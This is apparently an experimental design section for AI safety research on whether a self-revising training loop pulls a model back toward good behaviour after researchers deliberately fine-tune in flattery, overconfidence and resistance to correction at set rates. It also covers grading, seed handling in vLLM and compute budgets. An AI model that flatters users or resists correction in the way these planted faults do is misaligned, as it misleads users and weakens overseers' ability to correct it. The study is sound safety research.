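The main experiment needs a loop that could plausibly correct itself. In each round, a small open model would review its own answers against a written standard and revise them, and the next version would train on the revisions and a set of human-written answers. The standard, the human data and the training settings would stay the same throughout. Twenty unaltered copies of the model would first run for 30 rounds. If their behaviour kept drifting, the loop would have no good equilibrium and therefore no basin to measure.

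To measure distance from the good equilibrium, the researchers would have a separate, fixed model grade every version of the AI on questions that the loop does not use for training. The main measure could be the share of answers that flatter the user. The researchers should also record coherence and, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose, how much a fixed batch of corrections changes each version's behaviour.

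Experimenters would fine-tune copies of the starting model to flatter in 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of answers. They would do the same for overconfidence and resistance to correction. Some copies should learn to flatter in a different way, for example from different training examples that produce the same flattery score. If those copies then behave differently in the loop, the score leaves out something that affects the next version. Copies with random changes to their weights would serve as a comparison.

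If sixty copies were run at each level and all of them returned, that would be enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 5%. With three faults, five levels and 30 rounds per copy, that is 27,000 rounds of training. If a round took five minutes on one processor, the total would be 2,250 processor-hours. Stopping early at levels where many copies fail would reduce it.

Every request in every round needs its own random seed. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives requests in a batch the same random draws if they share a seed. If the next round reuses that seed, the draws favour the same words that training has just made more likely. In one model, reusing the seed this way reduced the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. With a new shared seed each round, the share ended at 0.95,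 and with a separate seed for every request it barely changed. A repeated seed acts like a constant push in one direction, which can shrink or remove a basin. It also makes the sixty copies less independent than the 3/N rule requires. Three models in the paper became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, which is another reason to use several measures.

The researchers would decide what counts as a return before the first run. A copy returns if all its scores stay within the range of the unaltered copies' scores for the last ten rounds. Copies whose scores are still changing at round 30 count as failures, and a few of them should run for another 100 rounds to show how many were just slow to return.

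Once the coarse levels show roughly where copies stop returning, the researchers can narrow down the edge by halving the interval between the highest level at which all copies return and the lowest at which some fail. They can then search for a mixture of the three faults that keeps copies from returning even when they start closer to the equilibrium. With only three directions, random mixtures would overstate the distance to the edge by a factor of about 1.7 if the edge is flat, instead of a hundred. But the search would cover only the faults that the researchers thought to plant.

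A second set of runs should leave out the review step, so that each version simply imitates the previous one. Comparing the two sets would show how much of any return to the equilibrium is due to the model correcting itself and how much is due to the fixed human data.

Finally, the same fixed grader should score a few dozen models that have just finished ordinary training, with no planted faults. If they flatter in 3% to 8% of answers and copies begin to fail at 40%, ordinary training leaves a wide margin for that fault. If copies begin to fail at 6%, some newly trained models already start outside the basin.
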